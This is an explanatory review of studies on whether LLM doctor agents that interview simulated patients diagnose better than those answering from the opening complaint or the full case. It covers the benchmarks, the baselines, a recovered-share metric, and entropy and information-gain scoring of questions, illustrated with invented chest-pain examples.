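# Does repeated questioning by AI agents improve diagnosis and triage?

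## How an AI agent questions a patient, and what its result is compared with

An AI agent for medical consultation is a computer program that interviews a patient in ordinary language over several rounds, then names the likely disease or advises how soon the patient needs care. Most evaluations of medical AI omit the interview and give the program a finished case description, written after a doctor has taken the history, examined the patient and ordered the right tests. Someone who types "my chest hurts" into a chatbot gives it far less information. Researchers therefore want to know whether the program reaches a better answer when it can ask questions first.

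The program is usually a large language model, trained on very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. Developers make it an agent by giving it a role, instructions and a way to act, and letting it take many steps in a row, each depending on the result of the last. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) built a simulated clinic from four such agents, each with its own instructions and private information that the other three cannot see.

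A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. For chest pain, it might be heart attack, then acid reflux, then a strained muscle. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis is correct, so a correct diagnosis in second place counts as a miss. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and at what level (ambulance, clinic, home), and it can succeed without naming the disease. Triage also has to consider how dangerous each condition is, so a one-in-ten chance of a heart attack is enough reason to call an ambulance even though heart attack ranks well down the list.

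### One round of questioning

The agent starts from the patient's first statement and a list of possible diagnoses. It asks a question, revises the list based on the answer, and then either asks another question or gives its conclusion.

Take an invented patient, a man in his forties who opens with "My chest has hurt since last night." The agent puts heart attack first, acid reflux second, and third pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. It asks whether the pain changes when he lies down. "It's worse flat on my back," he says. That counts against a heart attack and fits the other two, so the order changes. The agent asks whether it hurts to take a deep breath, and he answers that it stabs. Reflux rarely does that. A last question, about recent illness, brings up a sore throat the week before, and the agent commits to pericarditis. Had it answered from his opening words,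 it would have said heart attack. (A doctor would want an electrocardiogram whatever he answered, and some agents can order tests too.)

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence. Designers of agents have to build in some rule against it. In *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026), the agent lists three candidate diagnoses after every answer, each with a short reason and a confidence score, and keeps asking until one candidate reaches 95% confidence or 20 turns have passed. In *MEDIQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) divided the process into five steps that they could change one at a time. The model writes an initial assessment, decides whether it is confident enough to answer, writes a question if it is not, adds the reply to its record, and finally gives its answer. The division is useful because an agent can be good at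 one step and poor at another, such as asking an excellent question and then misreading the reply.

### The loop before language models

Programs of the 1960s already worked this way. Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, described one with three parts: a store of medical knowledge, a function that uses that knowledge to interpret signs and symptoms, and a function that picks the next test. The test-picking function weighed what a test might reveal against its cost and the cost of a wrong diagnosis. Some wrong diagnoses could have a much higher cost than others. Borst (1999), in a commentary also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, gives the example of 1,000,000 units for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for calling a benign one malignant.

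Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972), in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis*, put the patients themselves at the keyboard, in the admission clinic of a large hospital. Their program held 134 diseases and 320 questions, with an estimate for each pair of how often a patient with that disease would answer yes. After each yes it applied Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

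P(disease | yes) = P(disease) × P(yes | disease) ÷ the sum of that same product over all the diseases

The chest-pain interview illustrates the rule. All probabilities below are made up. The three candidate diagnoses start at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. In the same order, the probabilities that a patient with each diagnosis answers yes are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 for pain that worsens lying flat; 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 for pain on a deep breath; and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 for a recent sore throat.

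| After | Heart attack | Acid reflux | Pericarditis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Worse flat on my back" | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Stabbing pain on a deep breath | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Sore throat last week | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Warner and colleagues stopped a line of questioning once a disease's probability passed 0.90, which happens here at the third answer. That probability is probably too high, because multiplying in this way treats the answers as independent. Borst points out that independence is uncommon in medicine. Here, the same inflamed sac causes both the pain on lying flat and the pain on breathing in. Language-model agents mostly don't do this arithmetic. The 95% in Sanghvi and colleagues' system is the model's self-reported confidence.

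Gorry (1967), in *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, the thesis behind the 1968 program, had already compared asking step by step with having every finding from the start, using nine real cases of congenital heart disease. Starting from seven initial findings, the program requested 5.8 further tests on average, against 33 for the complete set. It ranked the same disease first either way in all nine cases, but that disease was wrong in six. The experiment therefore supports only a saving in tests, and nine cases are too few to support much more.

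Physicians seem to do something similar, at least some of the time. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, 1978) brought together the classic work on this from the 1970s. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts how researchers had physicians and students think aloud while they interviewed standardized patients, people trained to present a case. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses very early, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. The students did the same, but the experts' hypotheses were better. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) later added that experienced physicians probably test hypotheses deliberately only in difficult cases, and recognise the easy ones by their pattern. So forming hypotheses early and testing them is not enough to make a good diagnostician, and there is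 no obvious reason to expect it to be enough for a machine.

### The usual experiment

People who play patients are slow and expensive, and an experimenter may want thousands of consultations. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) describes the common solution, which is to have a language model play the patient instead.

In the simplest version, language models fill all three roles: doctor, patient and judge. The doctor agent is the model being tested. The patient model answers questions from a written case that only it can see, so the doctor agent can learn about the case only by asking. The judge compares the doctor agent's final answer with the correct diagnosis. In the set-up used by Sanghvi and colleagues, the doctor agent begins with "What brings you in today?", and the patient model must reply "I don't know" to anything the case does not cover. The patient model is never given the diagnosis,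 so it cannot reveal it.

Many experiments add a gatekeeper, a model that holds the case file and supplies examination findings and test results on request. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) uses one in an evaluation built from 1,000 published cases of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor agent receives one sentence with the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. At each turn it can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or give its final diagnosis, which it must do after 50 turns. The patient's script contains only what a patient could plausibly report. The gatekeeper returns results that the original doctors recorded and reports any other test as unavailable. The patient is deliberately terse, because one who recited the whole script at the first open question would give an advantage to doctor agents that ask few questions.

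Experimenters normally use the same patient model when comparing doctor agents, as *MedRoundsQA* (2026) did, so that any difference in score comes from the doctor agent. The simulated patient can still be unrealistic, and its faults can themselves produce gains in score.

The judge also needs scoring rules, because a free-text diagnosis is rarely just right or wrong. Sanghvi and colleagues accept synonyms and more specific subtypes of the correct disease, and reject anything more general. Ravenda and colleagues use a more lenient rule in their main results, counting an answer as a success if it names the right category of disease. Their best interviewer, a model called GLM 5.3 Flash, succeeded in 54.4% of cases under the lenient rule and 36.6% under the strict one. Accuracy figures from experiments with different rules are therefore hard to compare directly, even when the doctor agent is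 the same.

### Three conditions

Suppose a doctor agent names the right disease in 55 of 100 cases after an interview. That figure alone doesn't show whether the interview helped, because the same model might have got 40 or 60 right without asking anything.

Experimenters can run a model on the same cases in three ways. In the opening-complaint condition, the model answers from the patient's first statement alone, without asking questions. In the interactive condition, it starts from the same statement and may ask questions before it answers. In the full-information condition, it receives the whole case at once. One case in *MEDIQ* shows how much the opening complaint can leave out. The opening version describes a 40-year-old woman with difficulty falling asleep, reduced appetite and tiredness. The full version adds that she has grown irritable and hopeless, concentrates poorly, has lost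 8.8 pounds, and drinks a glass of wine instead of eating. These details make depression, which was only one possibility from the opening version, hard to miss.

Suppose the model with 55 correct answers after questioning scores 40 from the opening complaint alone and 75 from the full case. Its score after questioning is then 15 points higher than from the complaint and 20 points lower than from the full case. The claim that questioning improves accuracy is therefore incomplete without the comparison, and published experiments differ considerably in which one they make.

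Ravenda and colleagues found that every model did worse when it had to ask questions than when it was given full information. Their design cannot show whether asking helped, because no model answered from the one-sentence referral alone. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) includes a comparison with no questions allowed, in which one model scored 0.69 on limited information and 0.91 on full information. The difference indicates how much questioning could improve the score. Sanghvi and colleagues report a gain of 10.3 percentage points over a baseline that already interviews the patient. This is good evidence that one way of questioning beats another, but it does not show what questioning adds compared with asking no questions.

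The lower comparison point also depends on what the opening statement contains. Li and colleagues, like Ravenda and colleagues, provide age and sex at the start. The doctor agent of Sanghvi and colleagues has to ask for them, so its questions partly serve to collect information that the other two designs already supply. The opening complaint can also be highly informative. In 119 primary care encounters, *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) found that physicians had produced a correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of cases. Having a correct hypothesis somewhere on the list is easier than putting it first, but the figure is still a reason not to treat the opening-complaint condition as a start from zero.

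The score with full information is only an approximate ceiling on the score after an interview. The full case may include a test result that strongly indicates the disease, which would make the ceiling higher than most interviews could reach. The ceiling can also be too low. On 200 cases from a collection called CRAFT-MD, the full system of Sanghvi and colleagues scored 66.5% after its interviews, while the same underlying model scored 65.5% when it was given each complete case. That difference is two cases and could easily be chance. But the interviewing system also had helpers that summarised the conversation and proposed possible diagnoses, and the model given the complete cases did not, so the two runs differed in more than the information available.

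To learn whether questioning helps, an experimenter must compare at least the opening-complaint and interactive conditions, using the same model, cases and scoring. Li and colleagues did this and also tested a full-information condition. When they simply prompted models to ask questions, accuracy was 11.3% lower than when the models answered immediately from the same opening information.

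## How much accuracy questioning adds, and how much is still lost

Some papers report that questioning improves a model's diagnoses, and others report that it makes them worse. Most of this disagreement arises because the gains are measured relative to diagnosis from the opening complaint alone, while the losses are measured relative to diagnosis from the full case. Different baselines don't explain the fall that Li and colleagues found, because they also compared against the opening complaint.

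### A gain and a loss from the same interviews

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, tested all three conditions, with models that are now several generations old. Their test, CRAFT-MD, used 2,000 written cases, 1,800 from questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and 200 on skin disease. A simulated patient answered questions from the written case in lay language, and the model then picked one of four diagnoses. GPT-4's accuracy was 52.0% from the patient's first statement, 62.7% after asking questions and 82.0% from the full case. Asking questions added 10.7 percentage points, but accuracy was still 19.3 points lower than with the full case. The paper's heading for these results, "Conversational interactions reduce diagnostic accuracy", is true only in comparison with the full case.

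The recovered share combines all three scores in one number:

recovered share = (interactive − opening-complaint) ÷ (full-information − opening-complaint)

For GPT-4 this share is 0.107 ÷ 0.300, or about 36%. A share of zero means questioning added no accuracy, and 100% means the model was as accurate after the interview as it was with the whole case. A negative share means the model would have been more accurate if it had answered at once.

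Johri and colleagues also ran the test without the four options, so the model had to name the disease itself. The recovered shares below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | Answer format | Opening complaint | Interactive | Full information | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Four choices | 0.520 | 0.627 | 0.820 | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | Four choices | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 14% |
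| Mistral-v2-7b | Four choices | 0.448 | 0.426 | 0.637 | −12% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Four choices | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.395 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | Free text | 0.133 | 0.264 | 0.486 | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | Free text | 0.123 | 0.169 | 0.375 | 18% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | Free text | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.222 | 6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Free text | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.169 | 1% |

Answer options raise the raw scores considerably. A random guess among four is right a quarter of the time, and the options also give clues about the case. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% on their exam cases when given only the question and its options, with no patient information. GPT-4's accuracy from the opening complaint fell from 0.520 with options to 0.133 without them. Its loss relative to the full-case score rose from 24% to 46%, but its recovered share hardly changed. This is some reason to prefer the recovered share when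 comparing experiments with different answer formats, though results from one model are weak evidence.

The measure has faults. LLaMA-2 has a slightly higher share than GPT-3.5 in the four-choice test, even though it gained only 1.5 points from questioning against GPT-3.5's 3.2, because the full case helped it so little. Reaching 100% may also be impossible for any interviewer. In an example from Johri and colleagues, a man in intensive care has a sudden rash, and the written description records that the blisters survived light pressure but broke under firmer pressure, which a patient is unlikely to know. The model in that example also has to ask the man's age and sex, which may add a little to the apparent gain from questioning.

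Part of GPT-4's shortfall arose because the information was spread over a conversation. Johri and colleagues rewrote each finished conversation as a single paragraph, containing only what the simulated patient had revealed, and gave it back to the model. GPT-4's four-choice accuracy rose from 0.627 to 0.669. Mistral's rose from 0.426 to 0.513, which is above the 0.448 it had scored without asking any questions, so its questions had drawn out useful information that it failed to use in dialogue form. In the free-text test, the rewriting did not significantly change GPT-4's score and slightly lowered Mistral's, so the benefit may depend on having options to choose from.

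### Why permission to ask can lower accuracy

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama-3 on exam cases and a smaller set of skin cases. The 11.3% fall in accuracy they report is relative and averaged over models. On the exam cases, GPT-3.5 fell 3.4 points, from 45.6% with only the opening complaint to 42.2% when allowed to ask questions. It scored 55.8% with the full case, so the recovered share was −33%. GPT-4, however, scored higher when allowed to ask questions than with only the opening complaint on both sets of cases, which agrees with the gain in CRAFT-MD.

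Although they were allowed to ask questions, all the models answered straight away in most cases. When they did ask, some of their questions had no answer in the patient's record, and they often repeated those. Li and colleagues deleted the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote the rest as ordinary paragraphs. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the opening-complaint score. As with Mistral, the interview had collected useful information, but the repeated questions and the dialogue format had lowered accuracy by more than that information raised it.

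Li and colleagues then added the separate confidence step of their five-step process. The model rated its confidence on a five-point scale, explained its rating, and abstained if the rating fell below a threshold. The best version averaged three ratings. In relative terms, its accuracy was 22.3% higher than when the model was simply allowed to ask questions and 12.1% higher than when it answered from the opening complaint alone. The researchers report that it closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between the opening complaint and the full case, but the GPT-3.5 accuracies in their main results (45.6% from the opening complaint, 50.2% after the interview, 55.8% from the full case) work out to 45%. They also tried different thresholds and reported the best one for each method, which probably inflates the result a little.

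The written reasons seem to have helped mainly by improving the questions. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had listed current medicines but had not mentioned any history of liver disease, and its questions then covered yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. Accuracy fell when Li and colleagues hid the confidence step's output from the part of the system that wrote the questions. The early loss they found relative to the opening complaint therefore came from particular models given a bare instruction. Changing the procedure turned that loss into a gain for the larger models.

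### Losses against the full case

More recent experiments mostly report losses in accuracy, usually measured against accuracy on the full case. Some loss is expected whenever information is missing. For instance, *MedClarify* found that deleting a single category of findings from a written case lowered accuracy.

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 468 cases, 78 from each of six areas of medicine. In the interactive condition, the model started with the patient's basic details and chief complaint and could make up to ten requests. Average accuracy fell from about 48% with the full case to about 35% in the interactive condition, a loss of a little over a quarter. Zhan and colleagues give the average loss as 12.75%. This figure is in percentage points, since it matches the mean of the 15 models'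 differences.

Their procedure made the interviewer's task fairly easy. The model could request the whole "history of present illness" at once, and the simulator returned the text in its original wording. Unlike the agent in the chest-pain example, a model did not have to think of asking about a recent sore throat. Even so, three models that all scored 53.4% with the full case lost different amounts of accuracy when they had to request information themselves. Baichuan-M1-14B fell to 44.9%, Qwen3-8B to 39.5%, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning) to 33.9%.

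Some of the correct answers were also poorly supported. Zhan and colleagues required each model to support its diagnosis with three findings it had obtained. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right disease in 49.4% of interactive cases but gave full support in only 42.5%, so in at least about 7% of cases it was right without having collected and cited adequate evidence.

None of this shows whether the requests helped, because Zhan and colleagues had no opening-complaint condition. Rearranging the formula makes the difficulty plain:

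recovered share = 1 − (full-information − interactive) ÷ (full-information − opening-complaint)

A study that doesn't test models on the opening complaint alone can measure how much accuracy is still lost after questioning, but not how much questioning adds. The 15 models' 12.75-point loss, for example, is compatible with questioning that works rather well or does harm, depending on their accuracy from the opening complaint. If they had averaged 20%, their recovered share would be about 55%. At 30% it would be about 29%, and at 40% it would be negative.

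The same gap affects *MedRoundsQA*, which reports much larger losses. Its 15 models diagnosed 1,387 cases, first from a structured record and then by interviewing a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points. Kimi-K2.5 was the best interviewer, yet it dropped from 72.0% to 41.9%. Phi-4 lost the least, falling from 33.2% to 19.8%. Its loss was small because its starting accuracy was low, so a small loss in points doesn't show that a model interviews well.

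A judging model rated 90 to 99% of the models' questions as relevant, but the interviews brought out only 10 to 37% of the items filled in on the patient's record, depending on the model. Each model received a short note drawn from the case before the interview, which may have made some of those items unnecessary to ask about. The models therefore started with more than the patient's first words, and there was no run in which a model answered from the note without asking questions.

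Models stopped "early" in 45 to 100% of consultations, but this only means they stopped before the 20-turn limit, not necessarily too soon. Three resident physicians who used the same interface on 60 difficult cases averaged 48% correct and 7.3 turns, compared with 27% and 12.3 turns for five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early least often and used the most turns, but ranked tenth of the fifteen models in accuracy. The physicians' result suggests that the simulated patients had enough information for a much better score than the models achieved.

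Reviewers manually checked 943 wrong diagnoses from three of the models. In 30% of them, the model had never asked the few questions the reviewers thought decisive. In 40%, it had collected enough evidence but hedged between diagnoses or gave general advice about further tests. A model's interactive score can therefore fall because it doesn't settle on one diagnosis, and taking more history would not fix that.

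The results compare as follows, in percentage points. For Li and colleagues the figures are those of GPT-3.5 on exam cases.

| Study | Opening-complaint condition? | Interview minus opening complaint | Interview minus full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johri and colleagues, GPT-4, four choices | Yes | +10.7 | −19.3 |
| Li and colleagues, permission to ask | Yes | −3.4 | −13.6 |
| Li and colleagues, best abstention method | Yes | +4.6 | −5.6 |
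| Zhan and colleagues, mean of 15 models | No | Unknown | −12.8 |
| *MedRoundsQA*, range over 15 models | No | Unknown | −13.4 to −39.1 |
| Ravenda and colleagues, range over 7 models | No | Unknown | −24.8 to −36.5 |

Comparing a model's earlier and later diagnoses also doesn't measure the benefit of questioning if the new information doesn't come from asking the patient. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, report that every model they tested improved between its first diagnosis and a follow-up. In their pathology cases, the models had the clinical history and microscope findings for the first diagnosis, and the new evidence was laboratory results. If a requested result is missing from the original case, their simulator uses the true diagnosis to generate one. Improvement under those conditions is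 weak evidence about whether a model can interview a patient.

### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still lose a good deal of accuracy when they have to gather the case information themselves. In the experiment by Ravenda and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna ranked first of seven models when given the full case, with 83.9% accuracy, but only third after conducting its own interviews, with 47.4%. Both figures use the lenient scoring rule. *ClinVerse* (2026), which includes two GPT-5.6 models, also found that the ranking of models changes substantially between full information and interaction. A buyer who chooses a model by its full-case score might therefore miss the one that is most accurate after interviewing patients itself.

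To find out where the loss arises, Ravenda and colleagues gave six models the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, with its diagnoses removed. Each model then finished the consultation as if it had asked the questions itself. Accuracy improved for all six. Llama 4 Scout rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, recovering 24.4 of the 34.3 points it had lost relative to its accuracy on the full case. GPT-6 Luna rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, recovering 8.9 of 36.5 points.

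Most of the weaker model's loss seems to come from asking the wrong questions and ordering the wrong tests. GPT-6 Luna could make good use of far more information than even the best interviewer collected. However, the transcripts included GLM's written readings of scans and other images, so the weaker models received help with interpretation as well as questioning. Part of GPT-6 Luna's remaining loss of 27.6 points may also come from not having ordered a decisive test rather than from poor conversation.

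The size of a loss can also mislead when comparing two strong models. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients with one to four conditions at once and asked models to name the exact set. For single-condition patients in cases built from the DDXPlus dataset, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 76% with the full record to 22% after an interview, while GPT-5.6 fell from 30% to 27%. Gemini lost 54 points and GPT-5.6 lost 3, but GPT-5.6 finished only slightly ahead. The scoring is strict, since a model that names the right condition but adds a wrong one fails the case. With two conditions per patient, GPT-5.6 found the exact pair in 10% of DDXPlus cases with the full record and 6% after an interview, so most of the difficulty there did not come from interviewing.

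*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 333 cases written by clinicians, starting them with more than the opening complaint but less than the full case. In the single-turn condition, a model received an intake history with the complaint, its severity and duration, past illnesses, medicines, allergies and family history. In the interactive condition, it had up to 32 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in the interactive condition, GPT-5.4-mini 8.7 points higher and GPT-4o-mini 2.4 points higher. These are respectable gains, because the intake history already contained much of what an interviewer would ask for, but the tests must account for some of the improvement.

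Two other models instead became much less accurate in the interactive condition. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% with the intake history, not far below GPT-5.4's 67.3%, to 29.4%. DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%. DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians had marked as essential, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.4, so poor coverage of the history does not explain the drop. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed all the required tests and other clinical actions in only 13.8% of cases, but GPT-5.3-codex did so in 8.7% and still diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly, so missing actions are not a sufficient explanation either. The models may have had trouble managing a long exchange through the benchmark's command interface, which has little to do with medicine but would matter just as much to a patient.

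Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest interactive scores on these cases, at 90.7%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4%. Fang and colleagues report the single-turn comparison only for five other models. These three models' scores could therefore reflect excellent questioning, or cases that such models would mostly have solved from the intake history.

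## Measuring the information gained per question

Accuracy after an interview is a single score for the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which questions helped. To score each question, many researchers use information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains that the theory's formulas apply directly to medicine because a patient's disease and a test's result are both random variables. Unlike more established measures of test performance, these formulas also work when there are many possible diseases or a test has more than two results.

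### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how widely belief is spread over the possible diagnoses:

H = −Σ P(d) × log₂ P(d)

The sum runs over every diagnosis d on the list, and the result is in bits. Using natural logarithms gives the result in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all the diagnoses are equally likely, reaching 1 bit for two diagnoses and 3 bits for eight.

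Take another invented patient with chest pain. The agent gives reflux a probability of 0.5, muscle strain 0.3, and acute coronary syndrome 0.2. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood supply to part of the heart, and includes heart attacks. The entropy is

H = 0.5 × 1.000 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.485 bits

which is close to the maximum of 1.585 bits for three diseases. The agent is considering two questions. Question 1 is whether the pain burns after meals, and patients with reflux, strain and acute coronary syndrome answer yes with probability 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Question 2 is whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8.

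For each question, the agent calculates the probability of a yes. For Question 1, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53. It then uses Bayes' theorem to find the updated probabilities after a yes and after a no, and calculates the entropy of each updated set.

| | Chance of this answer | Reflux | Muscle strain | Acute coronary syndrome | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.485 |
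| Question 1, yes | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.735 |
| Question 1, no | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.369 |
| Question 2, yes | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.80 | 0.913 |
| Question 2, no | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 1.193 |

Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy, weighted by how likely each answer is. *MedKGI* (2025), which describes a diagnostic agent, gives the formula for a yes-or-no question about a symptom:

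expected gain = H − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

Question 1: 1.485 − (0.53 × 0.735 + 0.47 × 1.369) = 0.452 bits

Question 2: 1.485 − (0.20 × 0.913 + 0.80 × 1.193) = 0.348 bits

Question 1 is worth more bits because its answer is hard to predict and separates reflux from the other two diseases. A yes to Question 2 would change the agent's estimates more sharply, but it comes only one time in five. A measure in bits counts every confusion between diseases equally, so Question 2 gets no extra credit for detecting the disease that could kill the patient. The ranking of the two questions can reverse once some errors are counted as more serious than others. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this point with the same pair of diseases in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*. An answer that strengthens the case for reflux may increase the agent's confidence without settling whether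 acute coronary syndrome can be ruled out.

*MoBayes* (2026) gives a lower limit on the number of yes-or-no questions an interview needs. Each question removes at most 1 bit of entropy on average, so distinguishing K equally likely diseases takes at least log₂ K questions, rounded up. For the 134 diseases in the program of Warner and colleagues, the minimum would be eight. Real diseases are not equally likely, which lowers the starting entropy, but real questions rarely remove a full bit. Question 1, a fairly good question, removes less than half a bit.

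Unclear answers give even less information. *MoBayes* gives each answer a confidence c between 0 and 1, and replaces the probability P of that answer under each disease with c × P + (1 − c). At c = 1 the answer counts in full, and at c = 0 every disease gets the same value, so the answer changes nothing. If the patient in the example says yes to Question 1 and c = 0.9, the probability of reflux rises to 0.79 instead of 0.85. The average confidence in the *MoBayes* tests was about 0.9, so the loss of information per question was modest.

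### Whose belief the entropy describes

All the probabilities in the example are assumptions. An evaluation needs a source for its probabilities, and the choice of source can change a question's score considerably.

One option is to ask the agent for its own probabilities before and after each answer. These have the advantage of describing the agent under test, but they may be inaccurate. The maximum entropy also depends on how many diseases the agent lists. It is 1.58 bits for three diseases and 3.32 bits for ten, so an agent can reduce its entropy just by leaving diseases out.

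A separate model, fixed in advance, can keep track of the probabilities instead. Zhou and colleagues did this for the 49 diseases in DDXPlus. They counted how often each disease and each answer occurred in training records, then updated the probabilities with Bayes' theorem after every reply. The language model contributed only to the starting probabilities. A fixed classifier can do the same for how urgently a patient needs care. With this method, different agents can be compared, and an agent can't improve its score by sounding confident. However, the score measures how much information the answer gives the separate model, and the agent itself may have misread that answer.

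The information gained per question is easiest to measure when there is a known set of candidates, one of them is certainly correct, and a rule gives the answer to each question for each candidate. Games easily meet these conditions, but medicine mostly doesn't, because the patient may have a disease that isn't on the list.

Some evaluations use the idea of information gain without calculating it. *EvoClinician* (2026) defines the gain from an action as the resulting drop in entropy, and divides this by the action's cost. But its grader does not calculate the agent's belief exactly. It judges whether the new finding reduced uncertainty in a clinically meaningful way, and whether something cheaper would have done as well. That may be a sensible way to grade an action, but it does not measure the information gained in bits.

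### Becoming confidently wrong

Expected gain is an average over the possible answers, so the agent can calculate it before asking a question. *EvoClinician* defines realized gain, which depends on the answer the agent receives. Realized gain can be positive even when that answer moves the agent away from the correct diagnosis.

Suppose the patient in the example has acute coronary syndrome and is among the one in ten such patients who say yes to Question 1. Entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.73 bits, a much larger drop than expected, but the probability of his actual disease also falls, from 0.20 to 0.04. He then says yes to Question 2. The probability of reflux is now 0.54 and that of acute coronary syndrome is 0.39, and entropy has risen to 1.28 bits. Judged by entropy, the first answer was excellent and the second did harm, even though the second made the correct diagnosis about ten times as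 likely.

The agent was unlucky with the first answer but made no mistake. Such bad luck averages out over many patients. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, the logarithm of the true disease's probability rises on average by exactly the expected information gain. Inaccurate probabilities are a more serious problem. Suppose the agent ignores the patient's answer and reports 0.90 for reflux, 0.07 for strain and 0.03 for acute coronary syndrome. Its entropy drops by 0.93 bits, about twice the expected gain from Question 1, although it has learned nothing.

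*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models reasoning step by step. In some settings, steps that lower the entropy of the model's answer do not raise the probability of a valid answer on average. The proof shows only that such settings exist, not how common they are in medical interviews.

An evaluator who knows the right answer can avoid the problem by tracking that answer's probability. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) does this when training models to look things up. It rewards the model for raising the probability of the correct answer, because an entropy-based reward can be positive even when the model settles on a wrong one. On a logarithmic scale, the patient's yes to Question 1 would score −2.4 bits and his yes to Question 2 +3.4 bits. This method seems clearly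 better for scoring finished interviews, but it can't help an agent choose a question during a real consultation, since nobody knows the right answer yet.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, propose a different remedy. They worry that entropy can favour tests that reinforce a confident but wrong belief. If a patient starts with a very low probability of disease, a worthless test may keep it near zero and so keep entropy low, while a useful test might raise it. They therefore measure how far the result would move the agent's belief, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

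divergence = Σ P(d after) × log₂ [P(d after) ÷ P(d before)]

For single answers, divergence behaves differently from entropy reduction. A no to Question 1 moves muscle strain and acute coronary syndrome above reflux but lowers entropy by only 0.12 bits. Its divergence is 0.51 bits, larger than the 0.40 for a yes. Averaged over both answers, the divergence is 0.452 bits, the same as the expected information gain. The two averages always agree when the probabilities obey Bayes' theorem. They can differ when a language model estimates the probabilities by imagining possible results, as in the system of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, because those estimates may be inconsistent with each other. Divergence is also positive for any change of belief, including a change towards the wrong disease, so the agent that ignored its patient would score 0.53 bits.

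Even when a separate model tracks the probabilities, the remaining entropy does not fully predict accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared choosing the first question by entropy with choosing it by estimated clinical risk in 980 DDXPlus cases. After one answer, average entropy (scaled from 0 to 1) differed by only 0.001 between the two methods, but accuracy was higher when the question was chosen by risk, by 2.99 percentage points overall and by 6.80 points in cases that started with high entropy. Average entropy can hide which cases the agent is still unsure about and which disease it ranks first.

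### A test of the score in twenty questions

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* includes an experiment on whether these scores agree with human judgment. In a game of twenty questions, a model had to identify a hidden animal, place, food or object. Another model answered "yes", "no" or "pass", where "pass" meant that neither yes nor no clearly applied.

After each game, the researchers replayed it against a fixed pool of candidates (405 in the main set). Every candidate started with the same probability, which gives 8.7 bits of entropy. For each question, the researchers used an evaluating model to determine what the answer would be for every candidate. They multiplied a candidate's probability by 0.98 if it matched the actual answer, by 0.02 if it clearly contradicted that answer, and by 0.50 if the question had no clean answer for that candidate. They then rescaled the probabilities to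 add up to 1. Because the multiplier for contradictions is above zero, one mistaken answer can't permanently rule out the right candidate. The playing model was never shown these probabilities.

Late in a game there is little entropy left to remove, so raw gains from early and late questions are not comparable. The researchers therefore divided each expected gain by the entropy at that moment:

normalized expected information gain = expected information gain ÷ current entropy

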